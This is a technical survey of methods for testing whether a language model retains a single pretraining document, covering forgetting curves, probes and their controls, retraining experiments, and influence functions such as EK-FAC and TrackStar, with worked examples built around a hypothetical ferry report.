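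Scores rose right after each insertion and then declined. The rise was largest for original sentences, smaller for paraphrases and smallest for combined facts. When the wording of the passage changed with each insertion, the gap between original sentences and paraphrases almost disappeared. The 7-billion-parameter model gained more per insertion than the 1-billion-parameter one, but later checkpoints gained no more than earlier ones.

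Retainability fell in roughly a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of steps since the peak. The slope of that line is the decay constant *a*:

$$\mathcal{R}(q,t_1) - \mathcal{R}(q,t_2) \approx a \log_{10}\frac{t_2}{t_1}$$

With a decay constant of 0.25, the model loses a quarter of its peak gain each time the number of steps grows tenfold. Between 10 and 1,000 steps after the peak, it loses half. These are the decay constants for OLMo-7B:

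| Insertions | Probe | After 170 billion tokens | After 500 billion | After 1.5 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical copies | Original sentence | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| | Paraphrase | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| | Combined facts | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| New wording each time | Original sentence | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| | Paraphrase | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| | Combined facts | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.19 |

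The model forgot combined facts most slowly in five of the six comparisons, with the exception of the last checkpoint with varied wording. It may still retain less knowledge of them, because retainability is the fraction of the initial gain that remains, and combined facts gained less to begin with. For example, an original sentence that gains 3 nats and keeps 40 per cent would retain 1.2 nats, while a combined fact that gains 0.5 nats and keeps 60 per cent would retain only 0.3.

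Some of the combined probes were also easier than their name suggests. One ended with "the Martian democratic system", but the rest of it only reworded a single sentence of the passage. The results for this group may therefore reflect how well the model handles heavier rewording more than how well it combines facts.

With identical copies, the last checkpoint forgot more slowly than the earlier ones. Chang and colleagues traced this to the learning rate, which had fallen from 0.000280 at the first checkpoint to 0.000101 at the last. At a lower rate, each later batch changes the weights less, so the model loses less of what it retains. When they trained all three checkpoints at the same constant rate, the decay constants for original sentences were 0.29, 0.30 and 0.35, so the last checkpoint no longer forgot more slowly. For combined facts, the constant still fell slightly, from 0.28 to 0.25,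 so the learning rate may not fully explain the slower forgetting there.

The learning rate can also hide forgetting. Banaei and colleagues found that documents inserted early and late in training were about equally detectable at the end. The model had less time to forget the late documents, but it also trained on them at a lower learning rate, and these effects cancelled out. Scores at successive checkpoints showed that most of the early documents' effect on the model had faded.

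Batch size also affects how quickly a document fades. For original sentences at the middle checkpoint, extending the fitted line to zero suggests that the gain from identical copies would vanish after about 100 billion tokens, or about 3 billion with batches one-sixteenth the size. Both figures are extrapolated far beyond the measurements, but if a tester continues training with small batches to save money, a document will probably fade after far fewer tokens than in real pretraining.

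Chang and colleagues measured only probabilities, so their results don't show whether the models would have given the right answers.

### Reciting a text without being able to answer questions about it

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, distinguished storing a fact from extracting it, which here means answering a question rather than reproducing a passage. They trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with six facts such as a birth date, a university and an employer. They then fine-tuned the models on questions about half of the people and tested them on questions about the other half. The models had practised the question format, but could have learned the test answers only from the biographies.

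A model trained on one biography per person could predict the first token of each fact with over 99 per cent accuracy while reading the biography, but it answered only 9.7 per cent of questions about those facts correctly. It did best on birth dates, which always came directly after the person's name, with 33 per cent correct. Larger models and more training didn't solve the problem. A model with 682 million parameters still failed after 1,350 passes over the biographies.

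When each person had five biographies with different wording and sentence order, accuracy rose to 96.6 per cent. It was 41 per cent when only the wording differed.

Allen-Zhu and Li trained nearly linear probes on a model's activations at successive points in a biography. In a model trained on one biography per person, the probe predicted the employer with only about 2 per cent accuracy until the word just before the employer's name, where accuracy jumped to almost 100 per cent. This model had learned to predict the employer from all the preceding details together. In a model trained on five shuffled biographies per person, the probe was nearly perfect as soon as the person's name appeared. A question usually contains only the name, so only the second model could answer it.

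If a single website carried the ferry report, a model might likewise complete "Harbour master" correctly in the original text but fail every question about the closure. The model might never have been able to answer such questions, even right after training on the report, so failing them would not show that it had forgotten the report.

The other training data also affects the result. When Allen-Zhu and Li included questions about half of the people in pretraining, the model answered 86.6 per cent of questions about the others, even though each person still had only one biography. Giving some people varied biographies also improved answers about people who had just one. A tester comparing two models' answers about a document therefore has to make sure the rest of their training was the same. Real pretraining data contains many questions and answers, so the near-total failure in this experiment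 is probably a worst case. The Hubble models trained on inserted paraphrases allow a similar comparison on more natural data.

### Better answers about events the model never trained on

In *FICTIONALQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) also found that models could memorize a text without learning to answer questions about it. They had GPT-4o invent 100 events, write a structured fact sheet for each, and turn each sheet into documents in five styles, including news articles and blog posts. They then fine-tuned Llama and Gemma models on mixtures of 5 per cent fictional text and 95 per cent ordinary web text.

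The models memorized the fact sheets fastest, with the training loss falling almost to zero. But fact sheets produced the smallest improvement on multiple-choice questions about the events, even though they state the facts most directly. There were far fewer fact sheets than documents, so each sheet had to be repeated many more times to fill 5 per cent of every batch. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the list-like format from the effects of repetition and lack of variety.

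In another experiment, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on documents covering two-thirds of the events, then asked it about all the events. Each question had four options, so random guessing would score 25 per cent.

| Questions about | Before training | After training | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events in the training documents | 31.9% | 45.3% | 13.4 |
| Events the model never trained on | 30.5% | 43.4% | 12.9 |

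The gains differ by 0.5 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1.7 points even if every question counts as independent. The experiment therefore provides no clear evidence that the model learned facts about the particular events. The fictional documents did cause the improvement, since training on web text alone had no such effect, but what the model learned from them helped almost as much with events they didn't describe.

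Badly chosen options explain part of this. "Western and Eastern" was an option in almost a third of the questions, including some that began with "Who". Of the questions that the model newly got right, it had previously chosen "Western and Eastern" in 26 per cent of those about trained events and 30 per cent of those about the others. Other questions had two nearly identical options, such as "shared suffering" and "shared suffering and humanity", so even a model that knew the story could get them wrong.

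Accuracy on questions about the trained events rose by 13 points, but nearly all of that gain would have appeared without training on those events. A tester who asked only about them might have concluded that the model knew what had happened in them. The test is even weaker for a single document. This dataset has about 30 questions per event, and the standard error of an accuracy score on 30 independent questions is about 9 points. With questions about one document, a tester can detect only a large effect, and only by also asking similar questions about held-back documents.

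Randomly drawn details also help here. A model that has learned how harbour reports are usually written could use that knowledge to reject "Western and Eastern" as a harbour master's name, but not to choose between two surnames drawn from the same list.

### Linear probes on rare facts

A model's activations may contain knowledge that its answers don't show. *Inside-Out* (2025) defines a model as having hidden knowledge if some score computed from its activations ranks right answers above wrong ones more reliably than any score computed from its outputs. In three models, a linear classifier trained on activations ranked answers better than every output-based method tested, by an average relative gap of 40 per cent.

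In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether OLMo 2 models encode facts about rare subjects that they fail to give when asked. They chose people, places and other subjects whose names occur exactly once in the training data, and had another language model write four-option questions from the passages that mention them. The 7-billion-parameter model answered 53.6 per cent of the questions correctly, while a linear probe trained on its internal activations scored 84.3 per cent. They conclude that the model encodes these facts but often fails to retrieve them.

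The probe was trained to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, and 84.3 is the average probability it assigned to "correct" when the answer was correct. This isn't an accuracy, so the comparison is less direct than it looks. The score doesn't depend on how the probe rated incorrect answers, so a probe that called every answer correct would score 100. Ye and colleagues caution that the absolute values of their measures aren't comparable and rely on rankings instead, but a ranking doesn't show how the probe rated incorrect answers either.

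They also trained SAPLMA, a classifier that scores all four options from the model's activations and chooses the highest-scoring one. Chance accuracy is the same for SAPLMA as for the model's own answers, so comparing the two is fairer.

| Measure for rare subjects, 7-billion-parameter model | Result | Level without any knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Model's answers | 53.6% | 25% |
| Model's answers after five solved examples | 63.3% | 25% |
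| SAPLMA's choice among four options | 75.7% | 25% |
| Linear probe's average score for correct answers | 84.3 | About 50, if the probe can't tell right from wrong |

By this comparison, the gap is 22 percentage points. Giving the model five solved examples reduces it to 12, so much of the gap comes from how the tester asks. Some of the rest may come from random sampling, because the model's accuracy is an average over eleven answers, ten of them sampled at random, while SAPLMA always chose its top option. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the gap without examples was 11 points.

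None of these results shows that the knowledge came from the one passage with the subject's name. Ye and colleagues also tested the 7-billion-parameter model on current events from after its training cutoff. It answered 47.5 per cent of those questions correctly, and the linear probe scored 80.8, only slightly below the results for rare subjects. A probe can therefore score above 80 even when the model wasn't trained on any report of the event. The similar scores don't prove that the model learned nothing from the rare passages, because the two sets of questions aren't matched and some of the current-events questions may require only older knowledge.

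In their main analysis, Ye and colleagues excluded every post-cutoff question that any of their three models ever answered correctly, which lowered the probe's score on current events to 64.3. They did not apply this filter to questions about rare subjects, so it makes unseen events look harder than they are. The better control for a retention test is a set of questions about held-back documents, not filtered by the model's answers.

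### Controls for a linear probe

A probe can also score well because of what it learned from its own training examples. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) introduced a check for this. The tester gives each type of word a random label and trains a second probe of the same design to predict those labels. The labels have nothing to do with language, so the second probe can succeed only by memorizing them. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

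$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

A probe with 84 per cent accuracy on the real labels and 80 per cent on random ones has a selectivity of only 4 points, so its high accuracy is weak evidence about the model. Linear probes often have higher selectivity than more complex ones with similar accuracy, which is one reason to prefer them.

The random labels should preserve any irrelevant pattern that the probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model's internal state during its reasoning would lead to the right answer. States at earlier positions did so more often, so a probe could score well by recognizing position alone. The paper shuffled the control labels among states at the same position so that the control probes could use position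 too. The real probes still outperformed the controls by an average of 0.284 in AUC for Llama 3.1 8B. A tester using ferry, shipwreck and strike reports would likewise shuffle labels within each type.

The answer may also be visible in the prompt. Laubrock (2026), *Represented but misread*, trained probes to distinguish human from AI-written texts, but classifiers that used only words and short phrases also separated the texts well. If a word-based classifier succeeds on the data for a knowledge probe, the wording of the questions or proposed answers hints at the answer. Laubrock also kept all versions of the same source text together when splitting the data, so that a probe couldn't succeed by recognizing the topic. A tester should likewise keep all questions about one report, and all its paraphrases, on the same side of the split.

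A probe's score can also improve during pretraining for reasons unrelated to the document. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Probing Across Time*, tested about 62 checkpoints of RoBERTa, a model that fills in masked words. Classifiers that read grammatical information from its activations reached 97 per cent of their total improvement within the first fifth of training, while most tests of facts and common sense took more than half of training. A rising score may therefore mean only that the model has become better at representing text in general. The best control is to train the same probe in the same way on a branch that never saw the document, at the same training step.

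The design with 600 reports makes this control simple. Suppose each report gives the harbour master a randomly drawn surname. The tester pairs a question about each report with the true surname and with another from the same list, then trains a probe to tell which answer is right. Training the probe on the reports with 16 copies gives it the best chance of finding a signal, and the tester can then apply it to the reports with one copy. In the branch without the reports, the probe should be right half the time. In the branch with them, it would have to be right for about 57 per cent of the 150 single-copy reports to exceed chance at the 5 per cent level.

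### Whether the model uses the information

Even a well-controlled probe shows only that a classifier can read the information from the activations. The model's later layers may not use it. For example, *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) trained a probe on cases where the model had answered a procedural task wrongly. The probe identified the right answer from about 50 possibilities 73.9 per cent of the time, 37 times the chance rate.

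To test whether the model uses the information, a tester has to change the activations and see whether the answers change. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a method by Elazar and colleagues, who used a linear probe to find the direction in the activations that carries the information, removed that direction, and measured how much worse the model performed. The tester should also remove random directions for comparison, because any damage to the activations can make the answers worse.

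*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split a probe for true and false statements in Gemma 2 9B into separate features, then compared features that mattered only to the probe with those that also affected the model's answers. Switching off the shared features changed up to 27 per cent of its answers. Switching off the same number of probe-only features changed 6 per cent, and switching off random features changed 1 per cent. The probe's accuracy alone couldn't have shown which features the model was using.

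Ye and colleagues didn't intervene in this way. Their results could mean that the model fails to retrieve facts it has stored, or that the probe picks up signs of a plausible answer that the model never uses. To distinguish these explanations for rare facts, a tester could remove the probe's direction and check whether the model answers correctly less often. If it doesn't, the result would be inconclusive, because the model may be using another copy of the same information.

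A model can retain information without using it. If a probe can read "Edda Quill" from the activations of a model trained on the report, but not from those of an otherwise identical model that wasn't, then training on the report had a lasting effect. The intervention matters for the stronger claim that the model can use the report when it answers.

This distinction also matters when a tester compares a base model with its post-trained version. Laubrock asked six base models whether simple statements were true, including negated ones such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Probes could identify the true statements almost perfectly in every model, but several base models answered poorly on the negated ones. Their answers improved after post-training. Laubrock then copied activations between versions of the models and found that, from the middle layers onwards, activations at positions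 after the statement transferred the improvement. The change therefore lay largely in how the models turned information into an answer. If a chat model can name the harbour master and its base model can't, the base model may still have contained the name.

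## Estimating a document's influence on the model

The most direct way to measure how a document affected a model is to retrain the model without it. Training-data attribution methods try to predict the result from an already trained model.

### Training again without the document

In leave-one-out retraining, a tester removes one document, repeats the training run and compares the two models. The comparison can use the document itself, which gives its self-influence, or any other text. Because runs also differ by chance, *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) defines the true effect as an average over many seeds.

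*LoRIF* (2026) describes a test of 50 randomly chosen training sequences that required 2,550 training runs. For each of 50 seeds, one model is trained on the full dataset and 50 others are each trained with one of the sequences removed. Within a seed, all the models start from the same weights and train on the same batches in the same order, so only the missing sequence differs. This was feasible because the model was the small version of GPT-2 and the training set had just 1,024 sequences.

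Training models on random subsets of the data takes fewer runs than leaving out one record at a time. In the experiment by Meeus and colleagues with 1,000 models, each of the 1,500 records was in the training data of about 500 models and missing from the other 500. They could therefore use the same models to estimate the influence of every record on every other record. Leaving out one record at a time, with 500 runs for each, would have taken more than 750,000 runs. The drawbacks of random subsets are that the other records also vary between models, which adds noise, and that the result describes models trained on half the data.

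Neither approach is practical for a single document in a full pretraining run. The design with 600 reports avoids most of the computation by resuming from a checkpoint, but it measures only average effects over groups of reports.

### From reweighting to a formula

With influence functions, the tester calculates what would happen if a training example's weight changed very slightly, instead of removing the example and retraining the model. Statisticians developed influence functions in the 1970s, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought them into machine learning.

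Suppose that training has found the weights θ̂ that minimize the average loss *J* over *n* examples:

$$J(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(z_i, \theta)$$

Now give one example *z* a small extra weight ε. The best weights move to a new position:

$$\hat\theta_\varepsilon = \arg\min_\theta \big[ J(\theta) + \varepsilon L(z,\theta) \big]$$

If ε is −1/*n*, the extra weight cancels the example's share of the average, which is the same as removing it.

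At a minimum the gradient is zero, so

$$\nabla J(\hat\theta_\varepsilon) + \varepsilon \nabla L(z, \hat\theta_\varepsilon) = 0$$

This has to hold for every small ε. Differentiating with respect to ε and then setting ε to zero gives

$$H \frac{d\hat\theta_\varepsilon}{d\varepsilon} + \nabla L(z,\hat\theta) = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{d\hat\theta_\varepsilon}{d\varepsilon} = -H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

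where *H* is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of *J*. It describes how sharply the average loss curves as the weights move in each direction.

The tester usually wants the effect on the log-probability of some text *q*, called the query. By the chain rule, that effect is

$$I(z,q) = \nabla L(q,\hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

Multiplying *I* by −1/*n* gives the predicted change in the log-probability of *q* if the example is removed.

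The score is high when training on *z* and training on *q* would push the weights in similar directions. The inverse Hessian adjusts for the rest of the data, so a push has little effect in a direction that would make the model much worse on other examples. Koh and Liang describe this as the resistance of the other training points.

### A model with one parameter

A simple example is a model whose only parameter, θ, is the mean of its training data. If the data are 1, 2, 3 and 10, θ is 4. This value minimizes the average loss when the loss on a number *z* is ½(θ − *z*)². The gradient for the number 10 is 4 − 10 = −6 and the Hessian is 1, so θ increases at a rate of 6 per unit of extra weight on the 10. Removing the 10 means an extra weight of −1/4, so the estimated change in θ is −1.5. The true change is −2, because the mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2.

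The estimate is too small because it treats the curvature as fixed, although removing one of four examples also removes a quarter of the curvature. When one of *n* numbers is removed, the true change is *n*/(*n* − 1) times the estimate, so the error is negligible in a large dataset. The error can be larger when several copies are removed together.

| Training data | Numbers removed | True change in the mean | Estimated change |
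|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 10 | The 10 | −2 | −1.5 |
| 1, 2, 3, 10, 10 | One 10 | −1.2 | −0.96 |
| 1, 2, 3, 10, 10 | Both 10s | −3.2 | −1.92 |
| 1, 2, 3 and forty 10s | One 10 | −0.013 | −0.013 |
| 1, 2, 3 and forty 10s | All forty 10s | −7.44 | −0.52 |

With a second 10 in the data, removing one copy moves the mean by only −1.2, since the other copy still pulls it up. Removing both moves it more than twice as far, by −3.2. With forty copies, each one has almost no influence, yet together they account for nearly all of the mean's distance from 2. Duplicates therefore mask each other's influence, even when the tester measures it exactly by retraining. The formula doesn't correct for this, because its estimate for forty copies is forty times its estimate for one.

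### Near-duplicates in a small language model

Meeus and colleagues found that, in GPT-Neo 1.3B, records with near-duplicates had lower self-influence than unique records but were easier to reproduce. To create the near-duplicates, they took 100 questions and put five versions of each answer into the data: the original and four copies that each had one token replaced with a random one.

Records with near-duplicates are labeled "(near-)extractable", though the label fits some better than others. The overlap with the original answers had a standard deviation of 0.313, almost as large as its average, so the model reproduced some answers closely and others hardly at all.

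The influence of all the other records on the same answer is more informative than self-influence alone. The largest influence was on average 9.1 times the second largest for a unique record, but only 1.3 times for a record with near-duplicates. In one example that Meeus and colleagues plotted, the five largest influences came from the five versions of the answer. They found the same pattern in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, without planting any near-duplicates. One picture had a self-influence of 0.6680, and a nearly identical picture had an influence of 0.6681 on it.

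To find out whether the model retains the ferry report because forty websites ran it, a tester has to remove all forty pages together.

### Fitting the calculation to a large model

The formula needs the inverse of the Hessian, a matrix with one row and one column for every weight. For a model with 8 billion weights, that is 6.4 × 10<sup>19</sup> entries. The derivation also assumes that training reached a minimum, but training of large models stops well short of one. The Hessian may then have directions in which the loss curves downwards, where the formula makes no sense. The usual remedy is to replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix, an approximation that has no directions of downward curvature, and to add a small constant to the curvature in every direction (damping).

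*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) made the matrix manageable with a method called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) and applied it to models of up to 52 billion parameters. EK-FAC treats each layer separately. Within a layer, one token's contribution to the gradient is the product of the layer's input and the gradient that arrives at its output. If the two vary independently, two smaller matrices can replace the layer's full matrix, one recording how the inputs vary together and the other how the output gradients vary together. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, this means storing 17 million numbers instead of 16 trillion. Because the independence assumption is only roughly true, the eigenvalue correction then measures the actual size of the gradients along each direction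 that the two smaller matrices define.

The tester still needs a gradient for every candidate document. Grosse and colleagues point out that computing these for the whole corpus would take as much compute as pretraining. They tried using a text search to narrow the candidates to the 10,000 sequences with the most words in common with the query, but this misses influential sequences that share few words with it. They mostly searched at least 10 million unfiltered sequences instead, and processed many queries at once. They also left out the attention layers, so their scores don't cover the whole network.

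Gradient projection makes it possible to search the whole corpus. The tester multiplies every gradient by the same random matrix, which reduces each gradient from billions of numbers to tens of thousands while roughly preserving the similarity between any two. The tester can then store the shortened gradients and compare them with any later query's gradient.

TracIn, a method from 2020, avoids the Hessian. A small training step on *z* with learning rate η changes the log-probability of *q* by about η times the product of their gradients. TracIn adds this up over saved checkpoints θ<sub>*k*</sub>:

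$$\text{TracIn}(z,q) = \sum_k \eta_k\, \nabla L(q,\theta_k)^{\top}\nabla L(z,\theta_k)$$

Early checkpoints help because a document that the model has learned well may have almost no gradient left by the end of training. But the sum treats *z* as if the model had trained on it near every checkpoint. In single-pass pretraining, the model may have trained on it once, thousands of steps from the nearest checkpoint.

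### Checking the estimates

Koh and Liang tested their estimates by retraining a simple classifier of handwritten digits without each of the 500 most influential training images in turn. The predicted changes in loss closely matched the actual ones. Later researchers found that the match was often poor for larger networks.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, split the mismatch between influence estimates and actual retraining into five parts. First, retraining starts from random weights and may reach a different solution, while the formula starts from the finished model. Second, damping keeps the estimate close to the current weights. Third, the original training stopped early, so part of the change after retraining comes from training for longer, whichever example is removed. The last two parts are the errors from assuming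 a linear response and from solving the equations approximately. For most of the networks they tested, these two errors were at least ten times smaller than the other three parts.

Influence functions are therefore a good estimate of what Bae and colleagues call the proximal Bregman response function, rather than of the effect of retraining. This function describes how the finished model would change if one example counted more or less in training while the model's other predictions and its parameters stayed as close as possible to their current values. Grosse and colleagues found that EK-FAC estimated this function clearly better than plain gradient products did on a model with 810 million parameters. They did not check EK-FAC against retraining, and they say they don't address how well the function captures the effects of training.

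Other researchers have removed the highest-scoring documents and retrained the model. *DATE-LM* (2025) describes models trained on false facts, such as that a certain cheese came from Canada. Models retrained without the ten highest-scoring examples for each subject repeated the false facts less often than models retrained without examples chosen using simpler methods.

In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, so they knew which documents it had learned each fact from. With one document per fact, EK-FAC ranked the right document first 70 per cent of the time. With 50 documents per fact, it put only 45 per cent of the right documents in the top 50. TRAK, a projection-based method, fell from about 90 per cent to below 10 per cent.

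Yu and colleagues trace the failures partly to the gradient itself. If the model gives a token the probability *p*, the gradient of the usual loss contains the factor 1 − *p*. A token with a probability of 0.99 therefore contributes a hundredth of what it would without that factor, even if it states the fact. The rest of the document then outweighs the relevant words. In one test, the simplest gradient method found 1 per cent of the right documents with the usual scores, and all of them when they dropped the factor and counted only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens. On an outside benchmark, retraining without the documents that EK-FAC ranked highest lowered accuracy by 30 per cent with the usual scores and by 46 per cent with both changes.

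All these removal experiments used fine-tuning. The removal test takes too much compute for most work on pretraining, including *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining*, described below. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) did run it in *Under the Influence*, training small GPT-2-type models from scratch with and without chosen data. For facts such as "Warsaw is the capital of Poland", they deleted every sentence that mentioned both places, along with sentences that mentioned only one of them if that name was fairly rare. For the facts that only the model with the full data had learned, they then checked whether influence scores identified the deleted sentences.

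For these facts, at most 35 per cent of the ten highest-scoring sentences mentioned both names. In the models trained on Wikipedia, 66 per cent of the top sentences mentioned only one name. Those scores may still be right, since a model may learn partly from such sentences which answers are common. But 22 per cent were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to the scoring method, which scales every gradient to the same length and so gives a single name more weight in a very short text. A dateline like "Saltmere, 9 March" could score highly for the same reason. The study used a single seed, so some of these figures may be noise.

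### TrackStar and plain text search

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) ran the largest of these searches in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, using a method they call TrackStar. They searched all of C4, a web corpus of 365 million passages and over 160 billion tokens, for influences on an 8-billion-parameter model that had trained on it twice.

TrackStar divides each component of a gradient by its typical size, so that a few erratic weights don't dominate, and then compresses the gradient to 65,536 numbers. Next, it reduces the weight of directions that all the queries share, such as those produced by the wording of a question template. Finally, it scales every gradient to length one, because otherwise long or repetitive passages rank highest for almost any query. The stored gradients for C4 took up 87 terabytes.

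The TrackStar evaluation used 5,415 facts, such as the country a college is in. It checked whether the top ten results included a text that states the fact. It also estimated each retrieved text's influence with a "tail-patch", which measures how much the probability of the right answer rises after the finished model is trained for one more step on that text. The evaluation compared TrackStar with BM25, a standard search method that matches words, and Gecko, which compares texts by meaning. The mean reciprocal rank is 1 if a text that states the fact always comes first and lower if it comes further down.

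| Texts searched | Method | Facts with a supporting text in the top ten | Mean reciprocal rank | Average rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences | BM25 | 77.3% | 0.592 | +0.41% |
| | Gecko | 79.4% | 0.620 | +0.31% |
| | TrackStar | 49.6% | 0.365 | +0.90% |
| All of C4 | BM25 | 84.5% | 0.687 | +0.83% |
| | Gecko | 82.6% | 0.636 | +0.54% |
| | TrackStar | 51.5% | 0.338 | +2.11% |

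Text search was much better at finding passages that state the fact, but TrackStar's results raised the model's probability of the correct answer more than twice as much. Even the Wikipedia sentences that annotations link to each fact raised that probability by only 0.52 per cent on average. Some of TrackStar's results made sense as indirect evidence. For a question about a Dutch writer's native language, one top result gave his birthplace as Amsterdam. Others were irrelevant, such as a podcast announcement for a question about where Cadillac was founded.

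The texts TrackStar identified as influential supported the fact in question more often as models grew from 154 million to 8 billion parameters and as training went on. But in the largest model, those texts still had more effect than sentences stating the fact.

Performance on small tests poorly predicted performance at this scale. TRAK's mean reciprocal rank was 0.401 with 300 wrong candidates per fact, but dropped to 0.001 against all 19.6 million sentences.

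A tail-patch takes far less compute than retraining, and *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) reports that retraining from scratch supported its use as a measure of influence. But a tail-patch measures what the model would learn from one more copy of a text. If the model has already learned everything it can from the ferry report, another training step on it will change little, so a low tail-patch score doesn't mean that the report had no effect the first time.

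### Documents that teach a method

A document can also affect answers that it doesn't contain. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used EK-FAC to score 5 million pretraining documents against 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical problems per model. The models had 7 and 35 billion parameters.

For the 7-billion-parameter model, the answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents for 55 per cent of the factual questions, but for only 7.4 per cent of the mathematical ones. For the larger model, the figures were 30 per cent and zero. Some of the 5 million documents contained the answers to many of the mathematical steps, but those documents didn't score highly. The top documents for mathematical problems often showed how to do the calculation. For example, code or formulas for finding the slope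 of a line appeared in the top 100 for 16 of 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. A document that was influential for one slope problem tended to be influential for others, which was not generally true of factual questions.

Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models learned procedures from many documents and did not look up stored answers. They acknowledge that the models may instead rely on rare documents that their sample of 2.5 billion tokens missed, but they consider this unlikely, partly because the highest-scoring documents were so clearly relevant.

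A worked example in a textbook could therefore leave a lasting trace that a retention test based on its particular numbers would miss. The trace would also be hard to attribute to one document. In the work by Grosse and colleagues, an influence of 1 means that one more copy of a sequence would raise the log-probability of the whole answer by 1. Scores above 0.1 were rare, and for the eight queries they plotted, no sequence reached 1. Most of what the model had learned about each answer therefore came from many documents together.

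Grosse and colleagues also found that influence almost vanished when the key phrases appeared in reverse order. The ferry report names Edda Quill before it mentions the closed port, so it might have little influence on a question that mentions only the closure and asks for her name. It might have more influence on a question that begins with the ferry and the sandbank, because these come before her name in the report.

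### High scores for documents the model never saw

The influence formula doesn't depend on whether the model trained on *z*. It uses only the current weights, the curvature, and the gradients of two texts, and a tester can compute a gradient for any text. Grosse and colleagues define influence as the effect of adding an example, and say that whether it matches an existing training example "is inessential". In the first TrackStar test, the 19.6 million candidates were Wikipedia sentences, although the model had trained only on C4. Some of those sentences probably also occur in C4, but the method didn't require that.

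In the example with the mean, the training data are 1, 2, 3 and 10, and the 10 has an influence of 6/4 = 1.5. The number 12 was never in the data, but its gradient is 4 − 12 = −8, so its influence is 8/4 = 2. It therefore scores higher than the 10, which did raise the mean.

Estimated self-influence has the same problem in a more severe form. If the query is the document itself, the formula becomes

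$$I(z,z) = \nabla L(z)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

With the damped matrix in place of *H*, this score is positive for every text whose gradient isn't zero, and it tends to be larger for texts that the model predicts badly. A report that the model has memorized has a small gradient and a low score, while an unfamiliar report can have a high one. A high influence score therefore shows that training that checkpoint on the document would help with the query, but not that the model retains anything from the document.

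A tester can expose this by scoring documents that were held back from training, and by scoring the same documents in a model that never trained on them. The design with 600 reports allows both checks. The tester takes the 150 reports with one copy and the 150 with none and, at the same step in both branches, scores each report's influence on a question about its own harbour master, whose surname was drawn at random.

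| | Branch trained with the reports | Branch trained without them |
|---|---|---|
| Reports assigned one copy | The model trained on these | Never trained on |
| Reports assigned no copies | Never trained on | Never trained on |

We should expect high scores in all four cells, because training on a report that contains the right surname would teach the model that surname whether or not it had seen the report before. If the score measured retention, it would be clearly positive in the top left cell and about zero in the other three. The scores may even be lowest in the top left cell, where the model has less left to learn. Similarly, the number 10 has an influence of 1.5 on the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10, but 8/3, or about 2.7, on the mean of 1, 2 and 3, which doesn't include it. TrackStar scales all gradients to the same length, which would hide much of the drop for seen reports, but an unseen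 report's gradient would still point in the right direction for its own question.

If the top left cell differs from the others by more than chance, training on the reports had a lasting effect. But this evidence comes from comparing the two branches, and comparing their losses on the reports would provide it with much less work.

### What defenders of influence functions reply

Bae and colleagues argue that influence functions have not failed when their estimates match retraining poorly. They say that retraining also measures irrelevant effects, such as that of training for longer, and that the quantity influence functions do estimate is useful for finding mislabelled or harmful examples. This is a good defence of the method for those purposes, but not for a retention test, because influence functions estimate how the finished model would respond to a document now, not what the document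 did to it earlier.

Grosse and colleagues note that for small changes in an example's weight, adding and removing the example have equal and opposite effects. If a tester knows from the training data that the model trained on the ferry report, the score should estimate what the model would lose without it. But this assumes that training has reached a minimum, where every example still helps determine the weights. A single pass of pretraining doesn't meet this condition. If the model trained on the report near the beginning and has since lost every trace of it, the formula would give the same score as if the report had been in the last batch. In *Estimating the Effects of Sample Training Orders for Large Language Models*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) make a related distinction between removing an example and moving it to another point in training, which needs a separate method.

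Removal experiments show that influence scores can rank documents usefully, since taking out high-scoring documents changed what the retrained models learned. When Ruis and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model without such documents, its accuracy fell more than it did after random removals. But every document scored in these experiments was known to be in the training data, so the results don't show that the scores can distinguish a retained document from an unseen one.

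*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that attribution should instead be judged by whether it improves decisions about pretraining data, and that attribution's distinctive contribution is to explain why some examples help. The paper accepts that the examples that most influenced a model need not be the best ones to train on next. By this standard, a high score for an unseen document could be useful, since the document may be worth adding to the training data.

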